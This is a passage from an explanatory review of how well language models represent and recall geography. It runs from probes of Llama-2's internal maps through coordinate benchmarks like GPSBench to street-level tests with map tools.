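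Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the network uses something between labels and coordinates. In their account, it has a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. Larger models would add finer levels, such as neighbourhoods. A mesh with countries and states but few neighbourhoods would produce the scores in all three columns. Why training would fill in the coarse levels first is a separate theoretical question.

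### Older maps from word statistics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote a sharp reply soon after the paper appeared. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion. Among other complaints, he said the results were not new, and that you don't need a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. A 2009 study had recovered rough geography with latent semantic analysis, which only looks at which words appear in the same texts, and a 2017 study had done it with several other old methods.

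A 2012 study, cited in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from word co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings*. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that the language models of its day held little more geographic information than Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it.

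Gurnee and Tegmark answer that the earlier studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. The language researcher Sebastian Ruder wrote in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* that the map was unsurprising given the earlier work, and he asked for a proper comparison with the older methods.

In 2026, Barenholtz tested fixed word vectors on the same world list with the same kind of probe, and they reached an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59. They scored low partly because London in Ontario and London in England share a single vector. Vectors made for individual Wikipedia articles, which don't have this problem, reached 0.79, against about 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The gap in median error was wider, at 2,450 km for the article vectors and 760 km for Llama-2. Marcus was therefore right that word statistics give a rough map, but he was wrong to doubt that language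 models do any better.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used an even cruder baseline: spelling. He cut each name into fragments of two to four characters and predicted the coordinates from those alone, with no language model involved. Place names give away a surprising amount, through endings like "-ville" or a state's name in the string. Garg then asked how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the Llama-2 probe covers:

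$$U = \frac{R^2 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}.$$

| | World | United States | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling alone | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2-70B probe | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Share of the remainder covered, $U$ | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

For Llama-2-7B in New York, $U$ is negative because the probe does worse than a baseline that uses only spelling. Many New York names contain a borough or a number, and the numbers help indicate location because the city's numbered streets run in order. The probe's score of 0.359 may therefore not reflect a map of the city. It doesn't rule one out, since a weak map could produce the same score as a good reading of street numbers.

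Raw $R^2$ declines from the world to the United States and then drops steeply for New York. In the bottom row, which removes the effect of spelling, scores hardly decline from the world to the United States, and nearly all of the drop comes between there and New York.

### Cities in the Atlantic

Marcus also objected to the map itself, which puts some North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. He wrote that no person would think dozens of cities lie thousands of miles off the East Coast.

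This is weaker than it sounds, because when a place's location is uncertain, a probe that minimises squared error predicts a point between the candidates. Suppose the activations for "Birmingham" fit the city in England and the one in Alabama equally well. The probe would then predict the midpoint, at about 43° north and 44° west, in the open ocean south-east of Newfoundland, even if nothing in the network represents a city there. Similarly, it places towns that Llama-2 barely represents closer to the average location of all places.

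Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and Marcus's co-author on an earlier book, pointed out that the map's longitude runs from −180 to 180 with no sign that the ends meet. Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees apart but lie at opposite ends of this scale. The scale was the researchers' choice, though, and a different probe can avoid it. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted a probe on Meta's Llama-3-8B to predict positions on a sphere instead:

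$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\theta, \quad y = \cos\varphi\sin\theta, \quad z = \sin\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is latitude and $\theta$ longitude. The result was a recognisable globe, with an average error of 535 miles (860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. But he had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country. Even among places whose country it could name, the average error was most of the width of France.

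### Does the network use the map?

Davis's other objection, that the model may not use the map, is harder to answer. One test is to ask the model for the distance between a city that the probe wrongly puts in the Atlantic and one it places correctly. If the answer reflects the wrong position, the model is using the map. Davis offered "very long odds" that the answer wouldn't reflect it.

Gurnee and Tegmark had a different kind of evidence, which gave some support to the idea that the model uses location information. They found individual neurons in Llama-2 whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe and whose activity tracks location. They then ran Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text with one such neuron held at zero, and looked for the words whose predictions worsened most. For one neuron, many of these were "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active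 volcanoes in Europe. The loss on that word rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh of what it had been. For another neuron, most were codes for types of climate.

They also gave the model an unfinished sentence saying that a certain song, film or book was written in "19", and varied the activity of a single neuron that tracks time. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases. They report no similar experiment for places.

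In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, sentences that name a city and stop just before the country. Partway through the network, they altered the city's activations so that a probe would decode a more accurate location. The model's accuracy at naming the country rose by 0.18 percentage points. When they shifted the activations away from the true location instead, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

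The large fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because pushing activations increasingly far from their usual values may simply break the network, and Chen and colleagues don't report the effect of a random push of the same size for this task. The tiny gain was statistically reliable but is also hard to interpret.

In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires in the network's activations, then used a separate classifier to read the country from the last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. So location does affect later processing, at least a little. Because the answers were all countries, the experiment doesn't show whether the effect came from coordinates or country labels, and it isn't Davis's distance test.

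*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about spatial puzzles that don't involve real places. Its probes recovered spatial information from the activations with an $R^2$ of up to 0.40, and changing the activations shifted the answers, but the information was fragile and only weakly connected to the model's decisions. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) provides the clearest causal tests of a city map, but its network was trained on routes through Manhattan rather than on web text.

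### Larger models and newer ones

Gurnee and Tegmark hoped that larger models would eventually form detailed maps of cities. Godey and colleagues ran the world list through many families of models, from very small ones up to Llama-2, and found that $R^2$ rises steadily with size, though even the smallest models produce a recognisable map. Larger models have more activations for a probe to work with. To test whether this explained the rise, they padded the small models' activations with copies of the same activations, which didn't help.

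They also found that the errors of larger models are spread more unevenly across countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient can rise even when predictions for poorly covered places improve. If the errors for two countries fall from 10 and 20 to 2 and 8, the gap between them narrows, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.30 because the second country now accounts for a larger share of the total error.

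Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million documents from the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. The more often a country's name appeared, the more accurately the probe placed its towns, though the correlation was mild. A place's own population made no difference. This fits the idea that the map is less accurate where text is scarce, although they counted only the names of countries. Town names can't be counted reliably by matching words, because some, such as Fully in Switzerland, are also ordinary words.

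In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from April 2026, Decoupes and Guille tested 29 models at a scale between the world and a city, using France's 1,000 most populous towns. They fitted probes on 100 of the towns and tested them on the other 900. Larger models again did better, but storing the parameters at lower precision to save memory undid the gain. Models with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, did no better than uncompressed models a fifth of their size or less.

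Decoupes and Guille also asked the models for the coordinates directly. The best, Mistral-Small-24B, was wrong by 87 km on average, in a country about 1,000 km across. Some of the others had trouble writing minus signs. Brest is 4.5 degrees west of Greenwich, so a model that drops the minus sign from the longitude puts it about 660 km too far east. Such an error reflects how the model writes numbers more than where it represents Brest, which is one reason to look at activations as well as answers.

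None of this work repeats the three-scale comparison on a current model. Garg's reanalysis covers all three scales but still uses the Llama-2 scores from 2023. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tests only the city scale. It asked three newer open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, to describe the surroundings of given coordinates in Los Angeles and London, and used Airbnb listings for the reference answers.

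Without extra training, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 did worse in both cities than a description picked at random from the listings. Gemma 4 beat the random description on both measures of similarity only in London. The comparison slightly favours the random description, because it is written in the style of a listing. But the models' activations also showed little geographic order. When Chu and colleagues grouped the Los Angeles locations by similarity of activations and coloured the groups on a map, the colours were scattered almost at random.

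They then trained the models on listings from each city. When they entered the coordinates as ordinary digits, the map of Los Angeles stayed patchy, with abrupt jumps between neighbouring areas. When they replaced the digits with a numerical code that gives nearby places similar values, the districts became more continuous. For GPT-OSS, adding the code alongside the digits also worked. The trouble at city scale may therefore come partly from how coordinates are written, because two neighbouring points can differ in several digits while two distant ones share most of them.

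## Asking models which place lies at a coordinate

A linear probe shows what information researchers can extract from a model's activations, but not whether the model can use that information to answer a question. In *GPT4GEO*, Roberts, Lüddecke and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 directly for locations, distances, elevations and country outlines. GPSBench, from February 2026, focuses on coordinates and scores the same answers at the country, province and city levels.

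### What GPSBench asks

Truong and colleagues used GeoNames, a public database of places, to generate 3,400 questions for each of 17 tasks. Nine tasks are arithmetic on coordinates, such as finding the distance between two points. The other eight also require knowledge of the world. In one, four cities share a name and the model has to pick the one at a given coordinate. In another, the model gets two city names and has to determine whether the second is north, south, east or west of the first.

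The 14 models were all available in January 2026 and had no search, maps or code. Stronger models have appeared since. Truong and colleagues turned most models' built-in reasoning down or off. Their instructions didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning but allowed a model to show its working. More reasoning would probably have helped with the arithmetic. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), a separate test of models with up to 120 billion parameters, found that smaller models could catch up with larger ones only with reasoning switched on, especially on tasks that needed more than recall. It is less clear that reasoning would help a model remember which town lies at a coordinate.

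Place naming bears most directly on the scale gap. The model sees a question such as "What city is located at coordinates 48.8566, 2.3522?", and the scoring checks the country, the province and the city in its answer separately. These are the results for eight of the models, as of February 2026:

| Model | Country | Province | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 69% | 17% |
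| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 61% | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 60% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 49% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87% | 53% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 26% | 1% |

(Another table in the paper swaps the city scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, but a separate breakdown by model agrees with the figure here.) Across all 14 models, province scores ran from 26% to 73%. Of the answers that missed the city, 80.4% still had the right country. On the task with four cities of the same name, models got 99.5% right on average, but the cities were in different countries or regions, so a rough idea of where the coordinate lies was enough.

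### Memorised pairs or general knowledge

A model could name places correctly by memorising pairs of coordinates and names from GeoNames or Wikipedia. To test for this, Truong and colleagues shifted the coordinates by random amounts, with a typical size of 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 metres. A model that relied on exact strings of digits should fail once the digits change, but accuracy stayed almost the same. The models averaged 80.7% for countries and 7.4% for cities with clean coordinates, and 81.0% and 7.0% with the 1,000-metre shifts.

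Truong and colleagues conclude that the models have general geographic knowledge instead of memorised pairs. The test does rule out a dependence on exact strings, but it shifts the coordinates by only a kilometre, or about 0.009 degrees. If a model had memorised every city's coordinates to one decimal place, this would leave both rounded numbers unchanged about six times in seven. A one-kilometre shift should also make little difference to a model that is typically wrong by tens of kilometres. Shifts of 10 or 50 km would have been more informative.

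The small differences between noise levels mean little, because each level used different cities. Province accuracy was 5.8 points higher with shifts of 50 metres than with none, and noise can't have caused an improvement. Truong and colleagues report about 567 questions per level, but the models' scores on clean coordinates are all multiples of 1/175, which suggests there were only about 175.

Another test gave the models half of a coordinate and asked for the other half. For example, one question gives the latitude 10.33384° and the name San Diego, and asks for the longitude. The latitude rules out California. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 degrees, or about 10 km. The models averaged 8.3%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 12.4%. A model that had memorised all of GeoNames would have scored near 100%, so these models clearly hadn't, but they may have memorised some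 entries, most likely those for the best-known cities.

City accuracy also varied by region, averaging 14.7% in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but 4.5% in Africa, 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Accuracy on coordinate arithmetic varied much less. Distance questions, for instance, scored between 75% and 83% in every region. The models can therefore calculate with the coordinates of a point in India about as well as with those of one in Ohio, but they know less about what is there. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a multilingual test with 46,060 questions, likewise found that models answering from memory do worse on low-income regions.

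Truong and colleagues attribute the regional gap to uneven training data, and the web probably does contain fewer documents about a mid-sized Indian town than about one in Ohio. The density of towns may also contribute, because a place in much of India or eastern China has more other towns within 30 km that a model could wrongly name than a place in Nebraska does.

### How much of the fall comes from the scoring?

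The three levels cover areas of very different sizes, so a model with the same error in distance at every level would still get the country right more often than the city. The fall in accuracy from country to city therefore does not by itself show that models know countries well and cities badly.

Suppose that a model places each coordinate on some internal map, with errors that follow a normal distribution with a spread of $s$ km north–south and $s$ km east–west. The chance that it lands within $R$ km of the true point is

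$$P(R) = 1 - e^{-R^2/2s^2}.$$

If $R$ is roughly 300 km for a country, 100 km for a province and 10 km for a city, then with $s = 50$ the formula gives scores of about 100%, 86% and 2%. The scores drop even though the model in this example locates cities as accurately as countries, with the same error in kilometres.

A steep fall is therefore no sign of a separate weakness at city level. To see how far a fixed error can account for the real scores, choose $s$ for each model so that the formula matches its province score, then compare the other two levels:

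| Model | $s$ that fits the province score | Country: formula / actual | City: formula / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 km | 100% / 97% | 1.3% / 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72 km | 100% / 85% | 1.0% / 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82 km | 100% / 87% | 0.7% / 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 128 km | 94% / 59% | 0.3% / 1% |

The test with half a coordinate provides a rough check on these spreads. It involves only one axis, where the average model's score of 8.3% within 10 km implies a spread of about 96 km, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12.4% implies 64 km. The province scores give 86 km for the average model and 62 km for Gemini, which is closer agreement than one would expect from such crude assumptions.

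At the other two levels the formula fails in opposite directions. Real models miss the country too often and hit the city too often. Choosing different radii doesn't fix the problem at country level. The spread cancels out of the ratio

$$\frac{R_{\text{country}}}{R_{\text{province}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1 - P_{\text{country}})}{\ln(1 - P_{\text{province}})}},$$

and for the four models in the table this comes to between 1.4 and 1.7. A country only 1.7 times as wide as its provinces would have room for about three of them, and most countries have many more.

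Models sometimes miss the country partly because countries vary in size and many towns lie near a border, and partly because some errors are very large. If errors were normally distributed, the average error would be only about 6% larger than the median. *GeoAgent* (2026), which asks models to locate photographs, found a median error of 5 km for Gemini 3.0 Flash but an average above 900 km. Locating photographs is a different task, but a similar long tail seems to be present when models recall coordinates from names. In *Coordinates from Context* (2025), a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters was wrong by 326 km on average. If its errors were normally distributed with a fixed spread, that spread would be 260 km, and the model would name the right country only about half the time, less often than the weakest model in GPSBench.

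The size of the error also depends on where the point is. For their April 2025 workshop paper, *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, Stillman and Kruspe picked 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries and asked four open models to name the country. The best model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, got an average of 8.1 out of 20 right per country, with averages of 13.3 in Europe and 3.3 in Africa. If its error were the same number of kilometres everywhere, it would do worse in Europe, where countries are mostly smaller than in Africa and so easier to miss.

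These country scores are far below those in GPSBench. The models are older, but the points are harder too. GPSBench includes only places with more than 15,000 inhabitants, while a random point in Chad or Mongolia is likely to be on empty land. Counting every country equally also gives more weight to small ones. The strong country scores in GPSBench therefore apply to places where many people live. Stillman and Kruspe found better results for continents, where the same Llama model scored 16.6 out of 20.

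Models name the right city more often than the formula predicts, perhaps because they choose from a short list. Land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres, so if the 32,709 cities in GeoNames were evenly spread, each would have a circle of 36 km radius to itself. With $s = 50$, the chance of landing in the right circle is 23%. Cities cluster, so the real chance is lower, but a model may be able to name an isolated town with only a vague idea of where it is. Very precise knowledge of some cities' positions could also explain the result, but that is harder to reconcile with Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. It names the right city for 23% of coordinates but completes a coordinate to within 10 km only 12.4% of the time, and it should do better if it knew the positions of a fifth of all cities precisely, unless the two tests drew on different kinds of city.

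Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring also makes the models look worse than they are, because naming a neighbouring town earns no credit. In one of their sample questions, the coordinate is 41.12, −8.65 and the expected city is Canidelo, a suburb within 5 km of the centre of Porto. A model that answers "Porto" gets zero for the city. GeoNames also lists Wimbledon separately from London.

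They also found that wrong answers tend to be famous places. In a typical error, GPT-4.1 named Akure instead of Emure-Ekiti. A model could make this error because it has the location slightly wrong, or because it has the location right but the smaller town's name rarely appeared next to any coordinate in its training data. Stillman and Kruspe found the same tendency for countries. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 named more populous countries more often, with a correlation of 0.61, and named China and Italy most often.

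A score in kilometres, alongside the right-or-wrong score, would remove most of these problems but not the scale gap. Right-or-wrong scoring explains why an error of 50 or 100 km lowers the score so steeply, but not why the error is that large. Someone who knew Akure and its surroundings would not be off by that much.

*Should We Ask an LLM?* (Welscher, Smith and colleagues, June 2026) tested nine open models with place names instead of coordinates. The models were given news articles with one place name marked and asked for its country, its state or province, and its county. They were graded by F1 score, which counts both wrong and missing answers against a model and has a maximum of 1. The top score was 0.99 for countries, about 0.92 for states and 0.87 for counties. The county scores overstate the models' general ability, because the articles often contain clues and about three quarters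 of the places are in North America. Still, scores fall far less from countries to counties than in GPSBench, which suggests that models can often name the county of a town they couldn't find from its coordinates. The models also made a different kind of mistake. For places in Gori, in the country of Georgia, they failed to give the right district about 90% of the time, possibly because they confused the country with the American state.

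### Land or water

Willison (2025) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which a blogger, henry, drew world maps from language models without asking for a single place name. The blogger divided the globe into a grid and, for each point, told the model to answer "Land" or "Water" and nothing else. Where the model's probabilities were available, the brightness of the point was

$$\frac{p(\text{Land})}{p(\text{Land}) + p(\text{Water})}.$$

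Where they weren't, he asked the same question several times, usually four, and used the share of "Land" answers. Most maps had one point every two degrees, or 16,200 points in total. The model answered for each point separately, without access to its other answers.

In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the map changed with model size. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. The 1.5-billion-parameter model put more land in the north-east of the map than in the south-west. The 7-billion-parameter model produced smooth, rounded blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger versions added shapes resembling Africa and South America. Much larger models, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, produced recognisable coasts.

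The blogger took the blobs as evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised individual places should show spikes of land around large cities, which appear most often in the training text, with gaps between them. Smooth blobs suggest that the model treats nearby coordinates alike and fills in the space between places that appear in the text.

A reader objected that training text probably contains many tables of coordinates, including GeoNames and coastline databases, and that the maps may only show which patterns the models retained from them. This is plausible, but an objection about the source of the information is compatible with the blogger's argument about how the network stores it. A network could be trained on thousands of coordinates in tables and keep only a smooth summary. If that summary gives correct answers for new points, it is a usable world model in the sense defined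 earlier, though a crude one. The objection does count against any suggestion that the models learned the shape of the continents from ordinary prose.

The maps also show signs that the digits in a coordinate affect models' answers, as well as the location. One Qwen map has a faint cross at points whose latitude and longitude are the same number, a pattern unrelated to geography. Further training also affects map quality. A version of Qwen 2.5 specialised for programming produced a much worse map than the ordinary version built on the same base.

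On most of these maps, neighbouring points are two degrees apart, or 222 km at the equator. A model with a spread of 50 km could draw the coasts almost perfectly at that resolution, so a model can produce a crisp outline of Africa and still fail to find Emure-Ekiti.

### Judging direction by country

Reno, Nevada, is north-west of San Diego, California, but most people think it is north-east. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, found large errors of this kind in three experiments. They proposed that people store the relation between two places directly only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state, and that they otherwise infer it from the relative positions of the larger units. California is mostly west of Nevada, so people would infer that San Diego is west of Reno.

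Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested three models from 2023 for the same error. They wrote 14 questions about the direction from one well-known city to another and asked each question ten times. In seven questions, the positions of the states, countries or continents containing the cities suggest the wrong answer. The other seven served as a comparison.

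| Model | Larger units mislead | Comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 86% |
| Llama-2-70B | 7% | 89% |

The best-known question is the direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto. Toronto is about 210 km further south than Portland, even though Canada is north of the United States. On this question and a similar one, the three models were right 4 times out of 60. Their answers usually placed Toronto correctly to the east and were wrong only about north or south.

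Portland and Toronto make a poor test, however. Toronto is about 3,400 km away and almost due east, but the shortest route there starts slightly north of east, at a bearing of about 78 degrees, because shortest routes in the northern hemisphere curve towards the pole. "North-east" is therefore wrong by latitude but defensible as the direction of travel. San Diego and Reno don't have this problem, and neither do Memphis and Milwaukee. Tennessee is mostly east of Wisconsin, but Memphis is west of Milwaukee. On three questions of this type about American cities, the models gave 35 correct answers out of 90, so they do make this error, even if the famous Portland example exaggerates it.

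Fulman and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the error from text written by people who make it. That could explain the error for San Diego and Reno, which psychologists have written about for decades, but it is less likely to for Memphis and Milwaukee, whose relative position few people write about. For that pair, a model more likely combines what it has learned about the two states, much as Stevens and Coupe think people do. A network would make this error if it encoded which state a city is in well, but the city's position within the state only roughly.

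But the network may contain the positions despite this error. GPT-4 sometimes printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and then gave the wrong direction, so the information was there but the model didn't use it.

The GPSBench task on directions supports the same conclusion. It uses pairs of cities on the same continent, 200 to 3,000 km apart. A model whose estimates of each city's position had a spread of 90 km on each axis, and which worked out the direction from those estimates, would be right about 90% of the time. The 14 models averaged 51.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Some of the shortfall must come from names that several towns share, since the question gives no country. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 87.2%, so ambiguous names can't account for most of it.

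GPT-4.1 does better on some questions when given the coordinates. Truong and colleagues gave it ten questions in which the larger units mislead, and its score rose from 70% to 100% when the question included both cities' coordinates. On four questions about places that people wrongly imagine to be level with each other, such as southern Europe and the northern United States, it rose from 50% to 100%. On eight questions built around two other distortions, it scored zero with or without coordinates. These samples are tiny (the rise from 70% to 100% is three questions), and the published sample question asks whether Toronto is "northeast or northwest" of Portland, when neither answer is correct by latitude. On 66 questions about trips and nearby places from another test, adding coordinates raised GPT-4.1's score from 75.8% to 81.8%, or four more correct answers.

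A rise of this kind is ambiguous for little-known towns, because the coordinates might supply information the model never learned. But GPT-4.1 had almost certainly already learned the coordinates of Portland and Toronto. Adding them changed its method from relying on the countries to comparing the two latitudes.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong question?

Asking a language model to name the place at a coordinate may underestimate what it knows about geography. A person might be able to sketch a good map of Nigeria without knowing what lies at 7.4 degrees north and 5.5 degrees east, and the same could be true of a model. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) cites a similar finding from GeoLLM, a 2023 method for extracting geographic knowledge. Models could predict an area's population density and average income fairly well when the question described the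 surroundings, but poorly when it gave only latitude and longitude.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, offers a way to check. If a model has a detailed map but little practice at reading coordinates, some practice should bring the map out. Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 2,040 examples of each task and tested it on new questions:

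| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the city at a coordinate | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Choosing between cities of the same name | 99.7% | 82.6% |
| Direction between two named cities | 42.5% | 22.9% |
| Grouping cities, for example by continent | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| Spotting the city far from the others | 8.1% | 64.6% |
| Area of a polygon | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| Point part-way along a route | 6.4% | 25.3% |

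Training hardly improved place naming, adding about nine correct answers out of 1,020. We would expect this if the model lacks the knowledge, since learning that one coordinate belongs to Emure-Ekiti doesn't reveal the name of the next town. The result isn't conclusive, because the training was light and covered all 17 tasks at once, and Qwen3-30B was already one of the weakest models at place naming. Repeating the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro would better test whether practice can bring out hidden geographic knowledge.

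Several scores also fell sharply. After training, the model did slightly worse than chance at giving the direction between two cities. Truong and colleagues conclude that this kind of training improves calculation but weakens knowledge about the world. However, accuracy on compass bearings, which is pure calculation, also fell, from 90.5% to 78.2%.

Results from newer models so far come only from narrower tests. Choudhary and colleagues worked at street level, and a November 2026 experiment by Chu and colleagues covers only Los Angeles and London. The Chu experiment separates what models learn from fine-tuning about the places in the training examples from what they learn about the places between them. Chu and colleagues held back whole districts of each city, trained the models on Airbnb descriptions from the rest, and scored new descriptions by how close they were in meaning to the real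 ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

In Los Angeles, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.558 at locations from the training examples and 0.533 in the districts it had never seen when coordinates were written as ordinary digits. With the numerical code that gives nearby places similar values, it scored 0.556 and 0.552. The digits worked as well as the code for recalling a location but less well for working out what an unfamiliar one is like. The other two models showed the same pattern more weakly. Even with digits, GPT-OSS-20B did better in the unseen districts than copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations, which scored 0.521. A language model can therefore learn something about the areas between the places it reads about, even within a city, if it is given enough text about that city.

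## Asking models about streets, addresses and routes

People usually ask where a gym is, which pharmacy is nearest or how far it is to cycle to church, rather than what lies at a latitude and longitude, so a street-level test can start from names. In LimoBench, from November 2026, Choudhary and colleagues ask 82 such questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, the home of Purdue University, covering an area of 5.8 by 4.9 km. The correct answers come from a fixed copy of OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers maintain.

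### Seven kinds of question about one town

Seventy of the questions are plainly worded, ten for each of seven operations. The last column shows how GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored when it could use a map database.

| Operation | Example | Correct if | Luna with the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a named place | Coordinates of Universal Fitness | Within 50 m | 100% |
| Name the place at a coordinate | What is at 40.423297, −86.901085? | Right place or address | 100% |
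| Direction | Which way is a Purdue building from the restaurant Taste of India? | Right one of eight compass points | 100% |
| Route | Cycling distance between two named places | Within 1%, or 1 m | 100% |
| Places in an area | Pharmacies in a rectangle with two named places as its corners | F1 score against the true list | 99.3% |
| Nearest places | Five supermarkets nearest a school | F1 score against the true list | 98.9% |
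| Pairs | Car repair shops and pubs within 200 m of each other | F1 score against the true list | 97.2% |

Luna's overall score was 99.3% with the database and 3.1% without it. Nearly all of the 3.1% came from directions, where it got 20% right, while it averaged about 0.3% on the other six operations. Even 20% is not much better than the 12.5% expected from picking one of eight compass points at random.

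Without tools, some other models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0%, GPT-6 Sol 11.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 9.4%, while GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS-120B scored zero. Directions were also Gemini's best operation, at 40%. The results don't include OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the largest models would score higher.

More reasoning hardly helped, since a model can't work out a gym's address by thinking for longer. When Choudhary and colleagues raised Luna's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, a gain of less than one question out of 70. Each answer took 28 seconds instead of 6 and cost about four times as much. *MultiGlobeQA* reports a similarly small gain for Gemini 3 Flash, from 22.7% to 24.6%, when it reasoned before answering.

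Choudhary and colleagues also ran a small check in four cities, asking Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash to locate ten named places and identify ten coordinates in each. Average errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres, and were generally smaller in Chicago and New York than in Indianapolis and West Lafayette. The researchers attribute this difference to how often each place appears in training text. Indianapolis has nearly 900,000 inhabitants, so the larger errors aren't limited to small towns. But they ran the check only once, and one very bad answer can dominate an average of ten.

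An error of several kilometres means very little knowledge at this scale. Guessing the centre of the test area for every place in West Lafayette would give an average error of only about 2 km, if the places were spread evenly across it.

### One question, step by step

One of the route questions asks how far it is by bike from Wabash Valley Education Center to the Unitarian Universalist Church of Tippecanoe County. Answering it takes three steps:

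1. Find the education centre.
2. Find the church.
3. Compute the cycling route between them.

If the true distance is 3 km, which is within the benchmark's range of 0.8 to 6.4 km, an answer must be within 30 metres to count as correct. A model that places the education centre 300 metres too far from the church along the same road will answer 3.3 km, an error ten times the tolerance. Its answer will be wrong even if it does the third step perfectly, because it started from the wrong point.

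Usually both ends will be off. If the model's position for each place has a spread of 300 metres north–south and the same east–west, the spread of the error in the distance, treating the road as straight, is

$$\sqrt{300^2 + 300^2} \approx 424 \text{ metres}.$$

An estimate then has about a 6% chance of being within 30 metres of the right distance. To get half of such questions right, a model would need positions accurate to about 30 metres, as well as information about the streets between the two places.

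The same errors affect directions much less. Over 3 km, a sideways error of 424 metres changes the bearing by about 8 degrees, while each of the eight compass points covers 45 degrees. A model that worked out directions from positions with these errors would be right about 86% of the time at that distance, and more than half the time even for places 1 km apart. Luna scored only 20% and Gemini 40%, so strict tolerances can't fully explain their low scores. Either their positions are much rougher than 300 metres, or they don't use the positions they have, as GPT-4 sometimes didn't for Portland and Toronto.

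### What the map database adds

Luna queried the map through Limo, a set of 12 tools that Choudhary and colleagues built for looking up places, searching areas and computing routes. Luna had to choose the tools itself and pass the result of one to the next, and it made an average of 2.66 calls per question. The cycling question requires looking up two places and then requesting a route between them.

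Luna was also tested on twelve extra questions that use nicknames and descriptions, such as the cycling distance from "the barbershop next to Fresh Thyme" to the hotel inside "PMU", the Purdue Memorial Union. With the tools, it scored 95.8% on these at low reasoning effort and 100% at high effort, so its failures without tools don't come from misunderstanding the questions or being unable to plan the steps. GPT-OSS-120B used the tools less well, reaching only 73.6% with them.

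Limo does calculations as well as supplying map data, so its results don't show that Luna lacked only data. A rival set of tools gave Luna the same map in a database but no tool for computing routes, and Luna scored 0% on route questions. Luna could write its own database queries, but finding a shortest path that way amounts to writing a routing program, which is a harsh test of spatial reasoning.

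The clearest evidence of missing data comes from the two operations that need no calculation. A model that knows where Universal Fitness is can state the coordinates, yet Choudhary and colleagues report accuracy of at most 13.3% for locating a named place and close to zero for naming the place at a coordinate. On the longer questions, a model that starts from wrong positions gets the answer wrong even if it reasons well, so LimoBench results are weak evidence of how well a model would reason about streets it knew.

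The test also covers just one college town, with ten questions per operation. And its 50-metre tolerance can hide some useful knowledge. By the formula used earlier for country and city scores, a model with a spread of 200 metres on each axis would score

$$1 - e^{-50^2/(2 \times 200^2)} \approx 3\%$$

on locating places, although it would usually have the right neighbourhood. Scores are higher when approximate knowledge is enough. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), a model without tools scored 40.5 on a set of questions about specific geographic values, which the researchers explain by saying that a model can sometimes approximate them from memory. The full system, with specialised map tools, scored 85.9.

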